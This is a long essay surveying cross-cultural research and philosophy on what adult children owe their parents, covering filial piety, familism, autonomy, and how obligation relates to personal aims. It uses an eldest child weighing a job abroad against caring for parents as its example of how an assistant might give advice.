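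Japan is not the only exception to the rule. In the table on parents' pride, none of the four societies with a Confucian heritage (Taiwan, China, Macau and Japan) had a larger share of strong agreement than the United States. The highest shares were in Egypt, Nigeria, Indonesia and India. On the duty of care, agreement was 98% in China, 75% in Taiwan, 58% in South Korea and 26% in Japan, a wider range than the one between Portugal and Finland.

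*Family policy from a global perspective* attributes the Japanese result to a change in what generations expect of each other, as urban families gained access to public care for the elderly. If this is right, people's views of their duties depend partly on who else could do the work. An eldest child in Osaka who can call on a publicly funded carer is in a different position from one in a Chinese village without one, even if both grew up hearing the same stories about devoted sons.

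Views about raising children follow a similar pattern. King's College London reports that, of 24 countries, Japan (3%), South Korea (5%) and China (6%) had the fewest people who chose obedience as an especially important quality. In China 79% chose independence, more than in any other country except Norway and well above the 56% in the United States. *Family policy from a global perspective* has an index of autonomy that combines independence and imagination with a low value on obedience, and South Korea and Japan also rank near the top of it, alongside Norway and Sweden.

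In China, people overwhelmingly want independent children and expect those children to look after them. These aims are compatible, because a capable daughter with a good salary may be much better at supporting her parents than an obedient one without a job.

### What countries have in common

*Family Matters* (Ko, Pick and colleagues, 2020, corrected in 2021) compared how people in 27 countries rated social motives such as staying safe, gaining status, finding a partner and caring for relatives. The 7,296 participants had an average age of 24, an age when many people are looking for a partner. Even so, participants in every country rated caring for family above finding a partner, and the average difference was large, at 1.62 standard deviations.

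This is good evidence that concern for family is widespread, but it comes from comparing family with romance. In another of the team's studies, 3,214 adults ranked ten goals by current importance to them. They most often put goals concerning long-term partners, children and other relatives in the top two. The participants were interested in life coaching and had an average age of 47, and more than two thirds were women who had a partner or children. The list also had no goal for a career, a calling or personal growth. The closest was having other people respect one's status, which may be a poor description of what the eldest child wants from a job abroad.

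Pew Research Center's *What Makes Life Meaningful?* is based on answers in people's own words. In 2021, interviewers asked adults in 16 advanced economies what they found meaningful, fulfilling or satisfying in their lives, and an online panel in the United States answered a slightly longer version. Researchers sorted the 18,850 responses into 20 topics. Family was the most common topic in 14 of the 17 places. Health came first in Spain, material well-being in South Korea, and the society people lived in came first in Taiwan.

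Mentions of work varied much more. Occupation was mentioned by 43% of people in Italy, as many as mentioned family, but by only 6% in South Korea. Americans mentioned their careers about a third as often as their families. On this evidence, an assistant would be wrong to expect even a typical American to put career before family.

Percentages from different countries are hard to compare because some people gave longer answers than others. At least half of respondents in South Korea and Japan mentioned only one topic. Material well-being ranked first in South Korea with 19% and second in Spain with 42%. In the United States, 23% gave no usable answer, compared with 1% in Spain. Pew Research Center therefore emphasised the order of topics within each place. The survey covered 17 places, all of them fairly rich and none in Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

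The unusual results show that what satisfies people may not be what they aim at. Two women in Taiwan mentioned its convenient transport, many shops and health insurance. These are good reasons to enjoy living there, but few people would organise their lives around them. The topics also overlap. The answers about material well-being included "a decent income to support my family", so some of the South Koreans who mentioned money may have been thinking of their parents or children.

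In the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's surveys, participants rate how important each of several dozen abstract values is as a guiding principle in their lives. Schwartz groups these values into ten broad types. In *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures* (2001), Schwartz and Bardi found that the average ranking of the ten types was surprisingly similar across more than 50 countries. Benevolence (concern for the people one is close to) and self-direction (independent thought and choice) usually ranked at or near the top, while power and tradition usually ranked near the bottom.

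Because this order is shared, the eldest child's dilemma looks like a common human one. The care reply appeals to benevolence and the growth reply largely to self-direction, and people in most countries rate both very highly. Schwartz's scheme also separates concern for parents from deference to them. It counts helpfulness and loyalty as benevolence, but honouring parents and elders as conformity, which usually ranks in the middle, so an eldest child could be devoted to their parents without wanting to obey them.

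Krys and colleagues found in *Family Well-being Is Valued More Than Personal Well-being* (2021) that participants in Canada, Colombia, Japan and Poland valued their family's well-being above their own. Canada is among the most individualist countries, yet an assistant that told a Canadian eldest child to think of their own happiness first might be appealing to the aim that matters less to them. The result does not favour staying at home over working abroad, since the family's well-being may depend on the salary from abroad, and parents may be miserable if they see their child give up a career.

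### Differences within countries

A country's average is useful to an adviser only if people in that country have similar values. Fischer and Schwartz examined this in *Whence Differences in Value Priorities?* (2011), using three international datasets, the largest covering about 85,000 people in 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most, and rejected the strong claim that culture determines people's values. The main exception was conformity, the only type of value on which countries differed enough, and people within each country agreed enough, to make it a good candidate for a measure of culture. Conformity includes honouring parents, so nationality may be a better guide to people's views about deference than to how much they care about their families.

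Among the eight countries from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, differences between countries account for about 32% of the variation in people's answers about making their parents proud, and differences between people in the same country account for the other 68%. This calculation scores answers from 1 to 4 and gives each country equal weight. The split is almost exactly the same for the eight countries in the table on care for parents. These differences between countries are unusually large because both tables include places at the extremes.

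Without Egypt, Nigeria and Indonesia, the share for parents' pride falls from 32% to about 5%. Knowing that a user is from Egypt therefore helps an assistant a good deal in predicting their answer to this question, while knowing that a user is Japanese rather than American, Australian or Taiwanese helps very little. If we picked one American and one Japanese respondent at random from those who gave an opinion, the American would agree more strongly 42% of the time, the Japanese respondent would do so 19% of the time, and they would give the same answer 39% of the time.

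People in the same country can also disagree sharply. In Germany, 48% agreed that adult children have a duty to provide long-term care and 36% disagreed, so two Germans chosen at random would have about a one in three chance of taking opposite sides. In Egypt, where almost everyone agreed, the chance would be less than 1%.

Answers vary within countries by age, sex and income. Pew Research Center found that women in most places were somewhat more likely than men to mention family as a source of meaning. People under 30 were often more likely than older people to mention friends, work, education and hobbies, and people with higher incomes or more education tended to mention both family and career more often. Someone considering a professional job abroad is likely to be younger and better educated than the average respondent, so the national average may be a poor guide to this user's aims even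 if it fits most of their neighbours.

### Holding an aim and putting it first

Almost all the evidence so far concerns whether people hold an aim rather than how they rank it. The statement about making parents proud refers to "one of" a person's main goals, so somebody could agree strongly with it and just as strongly that their main goals included raising children, serving God and running a business. The answers don't show how many of the 80% of Americans who agreed would turn down a good job for their parents' sake.

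In some countries, people's first aim may be religious, which neither reply to the eldest child mentions. Asked which qualities children should learn at home, 82% of Egyptians, 75% of Indonesians and 73% of Nigerians chose religious faith, according to King's College London, compared with 4% of people in Japan and 1% in China. Egypt, Indonesia and Nigeria are also the three countries where almost everyone wanted to make their parents proud. A devout user in Jakarta might look after her parents because she believes that God requires it. An appeal to her love for them would be pleasant to hear but miss her main reason, and an appeal to her personal growth might seem irrelevant to her.

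Rankings are more useful to an adviser, but they depend on the question asked. Ko and colleagues describe a study in which 565 adults imagined what they would be doing "right now" if they were pursuing meaning in life, their full potential, or as much pleasure as possible. Participants then rated how far each answer reflected motives such as status, friendship and care for relatives. When they thought about their full potential, status ranked highest, and caring for family was no longer paramount. When they thought about meaning, family mattered more than finding a partner, but friendship and belonging mattered more than keeping a partner, unlike in the team's other studies.

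An assistant could also get different answers from the eldest child depending on how it words the question. If it asks how they hope to fulfil their potential, they will probably talk about the job. If it asks what gives their life meaning, they may talk about their parents or their oldest friends, and both answers could be sincere.

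## What do adult children believe they owe their parents?

Adult children in many cultures believe they owe their parents something, but they differ over what and why. For one daughter it is a weekly visit, and for another it is a say in her choice of husband. Some help out of affection or gratitude, and others because they think a good son or daughter has to. The World Values Survey included a question about whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care, but not why they might have one. An adviser needs to know the reason, because it affects whether telling an eldest child "your parents need you" appeals to the child's own aims or only to other people's expectations.

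### What families ask for

To find out what families ask for in practice, Fuligni and Tseng developed a 25-item questionnaire from informal discussions with American teenagers (*A Measure of Adolescents' Attitudes toward Family Obligation*, 2008). Twelve items concern everyday help and company, such as running errands, translating for parents and eating together. Seven concern respect, including making sacrifices for the family and following parents' advice about friends, college subjects and jobs. The other six concern adult life, such as giving parents money, living at home until marriage, living near them, and having them move in when they grow old.

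Taking the job abroad would help the eldest child fulfil a duty to give money but break a duty to live nearby. Obedience might even favour leaving, if the child takes the parents at their word when they say they will manage. Relatives who still insist that the eldest should stay must have something else in mind, such as the parents' comfort or the family's reputation.

Families may also ask different things of sons and daughters. *The History and the Future of the Psychology of Filial Piety* (Bedford and Yeh, 2019) describes Chinese communities in the 19th and early 20th centuries, where most elderly people lived with a married child, usually a son. A daughter supported her own parents only until she married, and after that her husband's parents came first.

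People in West Bengal have traditionally divided the duty in a similar way but explained it differently. In a village there around 1990, the anthropologist Sarah Lamb found that people spoke of a debt to their parents, which they repaid through *seva*, or service. Children fed and washed their aging parents, as their parents had done for them in infancy. Nobody expected to repay the whole debt. A bride, however, could end hers in a traditional Bengali wedding rite by throwing a handful of rice back to her mother and declaring that she had repaid what she owed. An eldest son and an eldest daughter from the same village could therefore send an assistant the same message even though they had grown up with quite different ideas of what they owed.

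### Gratitude and obedience

Filial piety can mean loving one's parents or obeying them. In early research, some psychologists found that filial attitudes went with harsh, controlling parents and a lack of independence and creativity, while others found that they went with warmth and close family ties. Kuang-Hui Yeh and Olwen Bedford thought the researchers had measured different parts of the same tradition, and proposed a "dual filial piety model" to separate them.

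Reciprocal filial piety is the wish to care for one's parents out of affection and gratitude. Authoritarian filial piety is obedience to the duties of a child's position in the family, even when this means suppressing one's own wishes. These duties include continuing the family line and protecting the family's reputation. In the questionnaire Yeh and Bedford published in 2003, the reciprocal statements include being grateful to your parents for raising you and talking with them often to understand how they feel. The authoritarian statements include giving up your own aspirations to meet your parents' expectations and having a son to carry on the family name.

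Bedford and Yeh trace the two kinds of filial piety to different periods of Chinese history. In Confucius's time, people explained it mainly by natural affection and *bao*, the principle that one should return help. From the Han dynasty (206 BCE to 220 CE) on, the emphasis shifted to deference, partly because a father's absolute authority served as a model for the emperor's. Someone who appeals to "Confucian values" could therefore mean either kind.

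People high in reciprocal piety tend to be more satisfied with their lives and better at understanding others, while those high in authoritarian piety tend to have more stress, anxiety and depression. These correlations have other possible explanations. Reciprocal piety grows out of years of good relations with one's parents, which could themselves make a person happier. It is also more common among people with more education and higher social status, while authoritarian piety is more common among people with less of both.

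The evidence is similar for adults who already look after their parents. *Filial piety and older adult caregiving among Chinese and Chinese-American families* describes authoritarian piety as a risk to carers' mental health and reciprocal piety as protective. But in *The impact of college students’ dual filial piety on filial practice*, neither kind was directly linked to how students behaved towards their parents once the researchers controlled for other factors. Both were linked to it indirectly, through the students' relationship with their parents.

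The distinction also applies outside China. *Applying the Dual Filial Piety Model in the United States* compared 276 Asian and white Americans and found that the two groups differed in authoritarian piety but not in reciprocal piety. Participants' collectivism predicted both kinds, while their ethnicity did not. An assistant would therefore have little reason to assume from ethnicity alone that an Asian American user was more grateful to her parents than a white American user.

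In many cases, gratitude is probably the eldest child's own aim and obedience is something other people demand, but there are exceptions. Yeh and Bedford think authoritarian piety meets a distinct need to belong to a group and share its identity, and some people would rather give up a career than let down the family name. A child can also profess gratitude mainly because an aunt expects to hear it. Gratitude and obedience often coexist in one person, so the eldest may want to help their parents out of love and also dread what the neighbours would say.

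### Familism

Researchers who study Latin American families usually ask about familism, the view that family support and loyalty come before individual wishes. Like filial piety, it puts relationships above individual needs, but it covers the whole family rather than only parents, and people expect to receive help as well as give it.

A questionnaire that Sabogal and colleagues published in 1987 separately measures how much people feel obliged to help relatives, expect their help, and look to them for guidance on how to behave. Among Hispanic people in the United States, the expectation of help stayed strong as people adapted to American culture, while the other two weakened. In 2003, Lugo Steidel and Contreras published a longer scale that also covers family honour and putting the family before oneself.

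A single familism score can therefore hide a difference that matters to the eldest child. One person might score high because they trust relatives to help, which would make leaving easier, since cousins and aunts could share the care. Another might score high because they believe in sacrificing themselves for the family, and would find it shameful to leave and let relatives share the care.

### Obligation without closeness

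Fuligni and Tseng report that teenagers' closeness to their parents declined equally in Asian, Latin American and European families between the sixth and tenth grades, roughly ages 11 to 16. Fuligni had begun his research by asking whether teenagers in the first two groups would stay closer to their parents. Studies of immigrant communities suggested that the groups differed instead in the duty teenagers felt towards the family as a group, even when their relationship with their parents was distant and formal. One Vietnamese American teenager said that Americans might be able to do whatever they wanted, but "to be a Vietnamese, you must think of your family first".

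In 1999, Fuligni, Tseng and Lam gave the family obligation questionnaire to more than 800 tenth and twelfth graders in the San Francisco area. Students from Filipino, Chinese, Mexican, and Central and South American families scored higher than students from European families on all three parts, sometimes by more than one standard deviation. That is a large difference, but the groups still overlap considerably. If the gap is one standard deviation and scores follow the usual bell curve, a randomly chosen student from the lower-scoring group would outscore one from the higher-scoring group about a quarter of the time.

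Financial need doesn't seem to explain the results. Filipino students felt the strongest obligation, although their parents were the best educated. The differences also persisted in families that had been in the United States longer. Migration Information Source, drawing on the same study, reports only a slight decline in obligation across generations. The main change was that third-generation students felt less obliged than immigrant students to support their relatives in adulthood.

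Later studies found a less consistent pattern. In 2004, Tseng found that among college students in the north-eastern United States, those from Asian backgrounds felt more obligation than those from European backgrounds, but Latino students did not. Students from African and Afro-Caribbean backgrounds scored higher than European Americans on respect and future support, though not overall. In China, Fuligni and Zhang found that urban boys felt less obligation than rural boys, urban girls or rural girls.

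Unlike the World Values Survey's statement about care, many items on this questionnaire have students rate how important something is "to you", but students don't rank family against anything else. Most of them were also too young to face the eldest child's decision, and their views may have changed later. Fuligni and Pedersen followed the San Francisco students and found that their sense of obligation rose considerably after they left high school.

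### When helping is rewarding and when it is a burden

Teenagers generally seem to benefit from helping their families. Telzer and Fuligni's *Daily Family Assistance and the Psychological Well-Being of Adolescents* used daily diaries from 752 teenagers aged 14 and 15. Those who helped their families were happier, largely because helping made them feel they were fulfilling their role, and helping generally wasn't stressful. Ten teenagers interviewed in South Korea for *Family Assistance Experiences of Adolescents in Marriage Immigrant Families* described helping as a natural part of growing up.

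The circumstances matter, however. *Mexican American Adolescents' Family Obligation Values and Behaviors* (Telzer, Tsai and colleagues, 2015) studied 428 teenagers from Mexican backgrounds and their parents. Every night for two weeks, the teenagers recorded how they had helped their families, and the parents separately recorded their own health, distress and bad news. The researchers measured the teenagers' anxiety, withdrawal and physical complaints at the start and again about a year later, when 337 families remained.

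Teenagers who valued family obligation more had fewer of these symptoms over time. Helping could protect teenagers or put them at risk, depending on the family's situation. It was associated with worsening symptoms only among teenagers who helped in response to sudden changes in a parent's physical or psychological distress. The researchers could distinguish these teenagers from those who helped just as much but regularly by comparing the two sets of diaries.

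If the same is true of adults, the eldest child could sincerely want to care for their parents and still suffer from being the one who drops everything whenever a parent has a bad day. A regular arrangement with the younger siblings might help more than either staying or leaving would by itself. But these were 15-year-olds who mostly helped with tasks such as cooking, cleaning and looking after siblings, which is very different from nursing a parent for ten years.

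The relationship with the parent matters too. *Filial responsibilities and psychological wellbeing among Chinese adolescents in poor single-mother families* found that teenagers who took on more responsibility were more satisfied with their lives and less depressed. The link with satisfaction depended on how warm their mothers were. A user who says caring for her mother makes her miserable may therefore be describing a problem in their relationship rather than rejecting the duty.

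Hernández, Uy and colleagues (2026), in *Neural representations of the value of helping the family during adolescence*, scanned young people's brains while they decided whether to give up money so that a parent or other caregiver would receive more. Among 19- and 20-year-olds, those who valued family obligation more showed weaker coordination between a brain region involved in reward and regions involved in self-control and understanding others, possibly because giving to the family had become more automatic for them. However, an earlier study of people about the same age found stronger coordination, and Hernández and colleagues recruited only 39 people in this age group. The scans can't yet show whether people who help their families are overcoming their own wishes or acting on them.

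### Debt, gratitude, friendship and special goods

Philosophers who write about filial duty mostly ask what children owe their parents, whatever the children believe. Their theories are still useful to an adviser, because each bases the duty on a different fact, and the eldest child may care about some of these facts more than others.

The simplest theory is that children owe their parents a debt for their upbringing. Under this debt theory, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Filial Obligation*, children must repay the time and money their parents could have spent on something else, even if their parents don't need repayment. Few philosophers defend the theory in this form. Confucius, Aristotle and Aquinas used the language of debt, but they meant that children owe their parents gratitude and reverence. *Duties to Aging Parents* gives two common objections to the theory,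 that parents have a duty to raise their children anyway and that young children don't choose to accept the benefits.

If the eldest child did owe a debt of this kind, the parents could cancel it, and "we'll manage" might be their way of doing that. The aunt who calls to complain would have no claim, because she lent nothing. The parents could also demand that the eldest stay, and staying would reflect the eldest's own aim only if repaying debts mattered to the eldest.

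Gratitude is a more personal reason. In Fred Berger's account, children owe gratitude for their parents' goodwill rather than for the benefits themselves, so a child owes none to parents who paid for a good school only to impress their friends. Parents have no right to demand gratitude, and it can't require children to give up control over the course of their lives. An eldest child who feels grateful already has a motive to help, and an adviser who mentions what the parents did for them appeals to that motive. But the theory gives little guidance on what to do. The philosopher Brynn Welch objects that it doesn't even settle whether a grateful child should pay for medical care or send flowers.

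Jane English (1992) argues in *What Do Grown Children Owe Their Parents?* that they owe "nothing". She thought that children ought to do many things for their parents, but out of love, as friends do, without tracking who owes what. The duties end if the friendship ends. Under this theory, staying is more reliably the child's own aim than under the others, because an eldest who doesn't love their parents has no filial duty for anyone to appeal to. But the theory fits poorly with what many people believe. The teenagers in the studies that inspired Fuligni's questionnaire felt a strong duty to their families even when they were not close to their parents.

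Simon Keller objects that people can't excuse neglecting their parents by saying they have drifted apart, as they could with a friend. Manyul (2014), in *New Issue of Dao, and Article Discussion*, doubts that everyone shares this intuition and suspects that many people outside Confucian societies think they can drift away from their parents. Joseph Kupfer objects instead that parents and children cannot be equals as friends are, because the parents shaped the child, who often still defers to them out of habit. If Kupfer is right, the eldest may find it hard to tell whether they want to stay or are used to giving way.

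Keller's own theory starts from "special goods", which a parent can get from almost nobody except their child, or a child from almost nobody except their parent. On this theory, children should provide such a good if their parents need it, the parents have provided special goods to them, and the children are able to. This helps answer the growth reply's proposal of paid carers and regular flights home. A carer can cook and clean, but probably can't replace a daughter who remembers her father before he was ill. In places without public care for the elderly, even ordinary nursing can become a special good, because nobody else is likely to provide it.

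None of Keller's conditions concerns what the child wants, so the duty could apply to an eldest child who feels nothing for their parents. Telling that child to stay would be external critique. But Keller says children have no duty to follow a particular career or religion, or to give more money than they can reasonably afford.

Welch combines gratitude with special goods and asks more of children. Children whose work doesn't pay enough to meet a parent's needs may have a duty to take an available job that does, provided this doesn't undermine the mutual respect between parent and child. For an eldest child whose parents mainly need expensive treatment, that could be a duty to go abroad. Relatives who assume that duty always means staying would then be mistaken about what it requires.

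### Being someone's child

All these theories start with a person and then add duties to their parents. The philosophers Henry Rosemont and Roger Ames think the early Confucians started with roles instead. As *On Confucian Role Ethics* explains, they read the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius and his followers, as saying that people consist of the roles they live. Rosemont imagined asking Confucius "who am I?" and hearing that he was first his parents' son, and then also a husband, father, teacher and friend. On this view he was those roles rather than someone who played them, and if one of them changed, he would become a somewhat different person.

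Role ethics removes the growth reply's contrast between the eldest child's family duties and the person that child wants to become. Caring for their parents would be one way of becoming that person, and neglecting them would harm the child as well as the parents. Of these accounts, role ethics offers the strongest case that family duty is the child's own commitment rather than just a demand from others.

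Other readings of Confucian duty also make it personal. Manyul describes an article in which the philosopher Cecilia Wee argues that Confucian duties to parents differ from debts because a child must carry them out with the right feelings, including reverence, and often through particular rituals. On this view, a son who pays for an excellent nurse but resents every bill hasn't fully done his duty. The relatives can't create reverence by shaming the eldest into staying.

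Role ethics still doesn't settle what the eldest should do. The eldest may also be a colleague, a wife, or a parent whose own children would benefit from the move, and someone has to decide how the duties of these roles fit together. People can also perform a role badly, so its existing rules can't be the only standard. *Role Ethics and Criticism* points out that Ames judges how people live their roles by ideas such as harmony, growth and meaning. By those standards, a family that relied on one child to the point of exhaustion would be doing badly even if everyone kept to their traditional roles.

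Role ethics is also a theory of what people are, but an adviser needs to know what a particular person cares about. Henry James's Owen Wingrave was the son of a military family, but the family's pride in soldiering didn't move him. An assistant that tells the eldest "you are their child" is stating a fact the eldest already knows. Some people will consider that fact the most important thing about themselves, while others will hear it as family pressure, like the pressure Owen's aunt put on him to be a soldier.

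## Can a duty be one of a person's own aims?

A duty can be one of a person's own aims. Psychologists with differing views on culture and autonomy agree on this, but they dispute whether other people's expectations make a duty less a person's own, and whether the answer varies between cultures.

An endorsed duty is one that a person accepts as their own, as opposed to one that others merely expect of them. Suppose the eldest child tells an assistant, "I'd stay because my family expects it." Staying may still be an endorsed duty, because a family can expect exactly what the eldest wants to give. For some people, the fact that the family is counting on them may even be part of why they want to give it. Advisers often assume, however, that doing something because others expect it is less one's own than doing it because one wants to. On that assumption, the eldest has admitted to not really wanting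 to stay, and the growth reply helps them act on the admission.

### Helping when family and friends expect it

In the 1990s, the psychologist Joan Miller and her colleagues found that Indians saw helping others as a moral obligation, while Americans saw it as a personal choice that depended partly on how much they liked the person. In 2011, Miller, Das and Chakravarthy used three studies of Indians and Americans to examine whether Indians found this obligation a burden. A stronger expectation that they would help family and friends went with more satisfaction and a greater sense of choice among Indians, but not among Americans.

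*A Cultural Psychology of Agency*, an overview of Miller's research programme, reports that Americans associated more satisfaction with acting autonomously than with fulfilling social expectations, while Indians associated high satisfaction with both. So being expected to do something didn't make it less satisfying for the Indian participants.

These are self-reports, and people may report the feelings they think they ought to have. An Indian son may say he is glad to help because he thinks a good son would be, and an American may understate how obligated he felt because Americans admire spontaneous kindness. Still, *I Felt a Strong Obligation to Help*, a conference poster by another team (Romens, Tuan and colleagues, 2019), reports a similar pattern among Indians and Euro Americans who had given someone support. Feelings of obligation influenced the Indians more, but were associated with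 negative feelings only among the Euro Americans.

In 2018, Emma Buchtel and colleagues compared people of Confucian heritage with people of Western European heritage. In the first study, 529 participants judged people who acted either out of obligation or because they wanted to. The Western participants judged the obligated people more negatively, relative to the willing ones, than the Confucian-heritage participants did. An adviser who shares the Western reaction may therefore think less of a plan when the user calls it a duty.

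Buchtel's team then asked about participants' own lives, using daily diaries in one study and situation sampling in another. In situation sampling, researchers collect real episodes from people's lives and have participants rate them. For Confucian-heritage participants, feeling obliged was more closely linked to wanting to act than it was for Western participants, and obligation had more pleasant associations. Wanting to do something was linked to positive feelings in both groups. The agreement between the two studies adds some support because their methods have different weaknesses, although the same team carried out both. Buchtel argued in a later commentary, *The joy of obligation* (2020), that Confucian-heritage culture makes meeting one's obligations more satisfying.

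### When a mother chooses

Children's behaviour offers evidence that doesn't depend on what people say about duty. *Rethinking the Value of Choice* (Iyengar and Lepper, 1999) describes two experiments that compared Asian American children with Anglo American children (White children of European descent). In the first, some of the children chose which of six sets of anagrams to solve. An experimenter chose for a second group, and a third group was told that their mothers had chosen.

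Anglo American children showed the most interest when they chose for themselves, and less when anyone else chose for them. Asian American children showed the most interest when someone they trusted, such as their mother, chose for them.

The second experiment used a computer game for practising maths. Hernandez and Iyengar (2001) explain in *What Drives Whom?* that some fifth graders made half a dozen trivial choices, such as which icon to use as a game piece. Children in the no-choice condition received the same icons that the others had picked, so any difference had to come from who chose. Anglo American children who had chosen for themselves preferred harder problems, became more absorbed and liked maths more. Asian American children were more motivated when their peers had made the choices.

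The second experiment repeated the main result of the first with a new task and with peers in place of mothers. A separate team partly replicated the result in *Who Makes the Choice?* (Bao and Lam, 2008). In three studies, each with 48 to 58 Chinese children, most aged about 10 or 11, freedom of choice mattered less to children who were emotionally close to the adult who chose for them. This suggests that the Asian American result depends on the child's relationship with the person choosing. A Chinese child may work happily on a puzzle her mother picked but lose interest in one picked by a teacher she dislikes.

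Neither experiment required a child to give up anything important. A girl who enjoys the anagrams her mother chose may object strongly twenty years later when her mother chooses her career. But the experiments show that another person's choice can increase someone's interest in an activity, which shouldn't happen if outside direction always makes an activity less one's own.

### Choice and preference

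Advisers often treat a person's choices as evidence of what they want, but this evidence seems weaker for Indians than for North Americans. Savani, Markus and Conner (2008), in *Let your preference be your guide*, reported six studies in which North Americans' choices followed their personal preferences more closely than Indians' did. They suggested that acting on one's own preferences may matter less to Indians' sense of control over their actions.

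People also differ in what they call a choice. In the five studies of *What Counts as a Choice?* (Savani and colleagues, 2010), Indians were less likely than Americans to describe actions as choices, whether the actions were trivial or important. When researchers had both groups perform the same actions, Indians counted only about half as many as choices. But Indians were more inclined to see an action as a choice when it involved responding to other people. An Indian eldest child might therefore feel that they are choosing most fully when they respond to a parent's need, and that is the case in which an American adviser would be most likely to suspect that they had no choice.

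Savani and his collaborators have found related differences several times since. Markus (2016) reports that Indians are also more likely than Americans to choose what an authority expects and less likely to buy things based on personal preference. These findings count as replications, but many come from overlapping groups of researchers, so they are less reassuring than the same number of independent studies would be.

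Following an authority's expectations doesn't show that a person endorses them. One daughter may enrol in the course her father favours because she trusts his judgment, while another makes the same choice because she dreads arguing with hers.

Markus cites a finding that Indian employees' decisions about leaving a job depend more on their connections with people at work, while Americans' decisions depend more on how well the job suits them. In another study, Indians expressed more concern than Americans did for co-workers, extended family and community when thinking about their performance at work. The eldest child's excitement about the job abroad could include this kind of concern, so "what your family expects" may be a reason both for and against taking it.

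These differences also exist within countries. In the United States, Stephens, Fryberg and Markus (2011) found in *When choice does not equal freedom* that working-class participants associated choice less with freedom and more with difficulty and negative feelings than middle-class participants did. Working-class observers preferred a shirt that a woman had accepted from someone else to one she had chosen for herself. An assistant that associated these attitudes only with Asia would misunderstand many Americans.

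### A task for professionals

The most striking result comes from a study by Ritu Tripathi, Daniel Cervone and Krishna Savani (2018). They recruited 106 office professionals in the United States and 106 in India, mostly through multinational companies. About nine in ten were men. The participants volunteered, without pay, to choose the better poster in each of a series of pairs about environmentalism. They could stop whenever they liked, up to a limit of an hour, and the researchers used the time they spent as a measure of motivation.

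Participants received one of three sets of instructions. The autonomy-supportive version began "It's your choice!" and told them to rely on their own discretion. The obligations-oriented version said they should look at each poster carefully and make a sound decision. A neutral version left out both kinds of language.

| Instructions | Americans | Indians |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy-supportive | about 23 minutes | about 5 minutes |
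| Obligations-oriented | about 7 minutes | about 24 minutes |

With the autonomy-supportive instructions, all but one of the Americans worked longer than any of the Indians. In each country, average working times differed by at least 2.7 standard deviations between the two kinds of instruction. If the times followed a bell curve, a random person given the more effective instructions would work longer than a random person given the less effective ones about 97% of the time.

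The obligation-oriented instructions ("you should") seem to have discouraged Americans and encouraged Indians. In both countries, people who received neutral instructions behaved much like those who received autonomy-supportive ones, so there is little sign that being told they were free made Americans work longer or discouraged Indians. The researchers concluded that support for autonomy motivates Americans and demotivates Indians, but this is true only in comparison with the obligation-oriented instructions.

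The instructions also differed in content as well as tone. The obligations-oriented version told participants to study both the text and the picture before deciding. Indian participants may have responded to this clear account of what good work involved. That can't be the whole explanation, because Americans received the same instructions and left early.

A gap this wide is unusual in psychology, especially from changing a few sentences, so there is reason for caution until other teams have repeated the experiment. Tripathi's team randomly split the sample into halves and found the same result in both. A few unusual people therefore didn't produce it, but any peculiarity in the recruitment or the task would have affected both halves equally. An earlier experiment by the same three researchers had a different result. Americans solved more everyday problems after reading words related to autonomy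 than after reading words related to constraint, but Indians did equally well after either.

In a second study, Tripathi's team asked 40 Americans and 52 Indians which instructions would persuade other people to spend longer on the task. 85% of Americans chose the autonomy-supportive version, and some of them found the alternative "too bossy". Among Indians, 62% recommended the obligations-oriented version, often because they thought it would lead to better work. The other 38% recommended the autonomy-supportive version, so the two groups overlapped far more in their opinions than they had in their behaviour. The sample was also selective, because about half of the Indian volunteers had failed a test of whether they were reading carefully.

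Research in real workplaces provides some independent support. In 2000, Robert and colleagues studied employees in the United States, Mexico, Poland and India, and found that Indian employees with more power to make their own decisions were less satisfied with their jobs. Both studies concern work, however, where people may like clear instructions for practical reasons. They may not want similar instructions from relatives about how to live.

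### Autonomy without independence

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, which holds that everyone needs autonomy, whatever their culture. The experiments above seem to contradict this, but supporters of the theory reply that their critics have confused autonomy with independence. In their sense, people act autonomously when they endorse what they do, and independently when they don't rely on other people or follow their wishes. A nurse who follows a doctor's protocol because she thinks it is right is therefore autonomous, even though she isn't acting independently. A teenager may defy his father only because his friends would laugh at him otherwise, in which case he acts independently of his father without acting autonomously.

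The theory distinguishes several kinds of reason according to how far a person has made them their own. The eldest child might look after the parents for any of these:

- Relatives would cut them off if they refused (an external reason).
- They would feel guilty or ashamed if they refused (an introjected reason, one that a person has absorbed without really accepting).
- They believe that caring for parents is important (an identified reason).
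- Caring for parents fits with everything else they value (an integrated reason).

In the last two cases, the eldest endorses the duty, so self-determination theory would count staying as autonomous even if every relative had demanded it.

Chirkov, Ryan, Kim and Kaplan tested this account in 2003 by asking 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States to rate their reasons for following practices typical of individualist and collectivist societies. In all four countries, people who endorsed their reasons more fully had higher well-being. Participants also found it easier to endorse practices that treat people as equals than practices that involve hierarchy. This suggests that people would find it easier to make a duty to help a brother their own than a duty to obey a father.

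Chen, Vansteenkiste and Beyers (2013) studied the two meanings of autonomy separately among Chinese adolescents. Well-being was related to whether the adolescents endorsed their reasons for their decisions, but not to how independently they made them. This held whether or not they were strongly collectivist. Pan, Gauvain and Schwartz (2013) cite further evidence that autonomy matters outside the West, including a link with well-being among Singaporeans. They also report that in Bao and Lam's research, autonomy in the sense of feeling that their work was their own helped Chinese children's motivation at school, however well they got on with their teachers. These same children could do without freedom of choice when they were close to the adult who chose for them.

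*The Chinese Classroom Paradox* suggests how someone else's demand can become a person's own reason. Chinese children saw the same behaviour by teachers as less controlling than American children did, and they reported more motivation in class. In both countries, children who were close to their teachers felt less controlled. Closeness was related to motivation partly through internalization, which means taking on a value or rule as one's own. A similar process could explain why Asian American children enjoyed the puzzles their mothers had picked.

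The Turkish psychologist Çiğdem Kağıtçıbaşı made a related point by separating two questions that talk of "independence" tends to combine. One is whether people direct their own lives or let others direct them. The other is how close or separate they are from other people. The answers can vary freely, which gives four kinds of self:

| | Close to family | Separate from family |
|---|---|---|
| **Directs own life** | Autonomous-related: the eldest weighs the offer for themselves, and the parents' comfort is a large part of what they weigh | Autonomous-separate: the eldest decides mainly by what the job offers them |
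| **Lets others direct it** | Heteronomous-related: the eldest loves the parents and does whatever they say | Heteronomous-separate: the eldest feels distant from the family but does as the relatives say |

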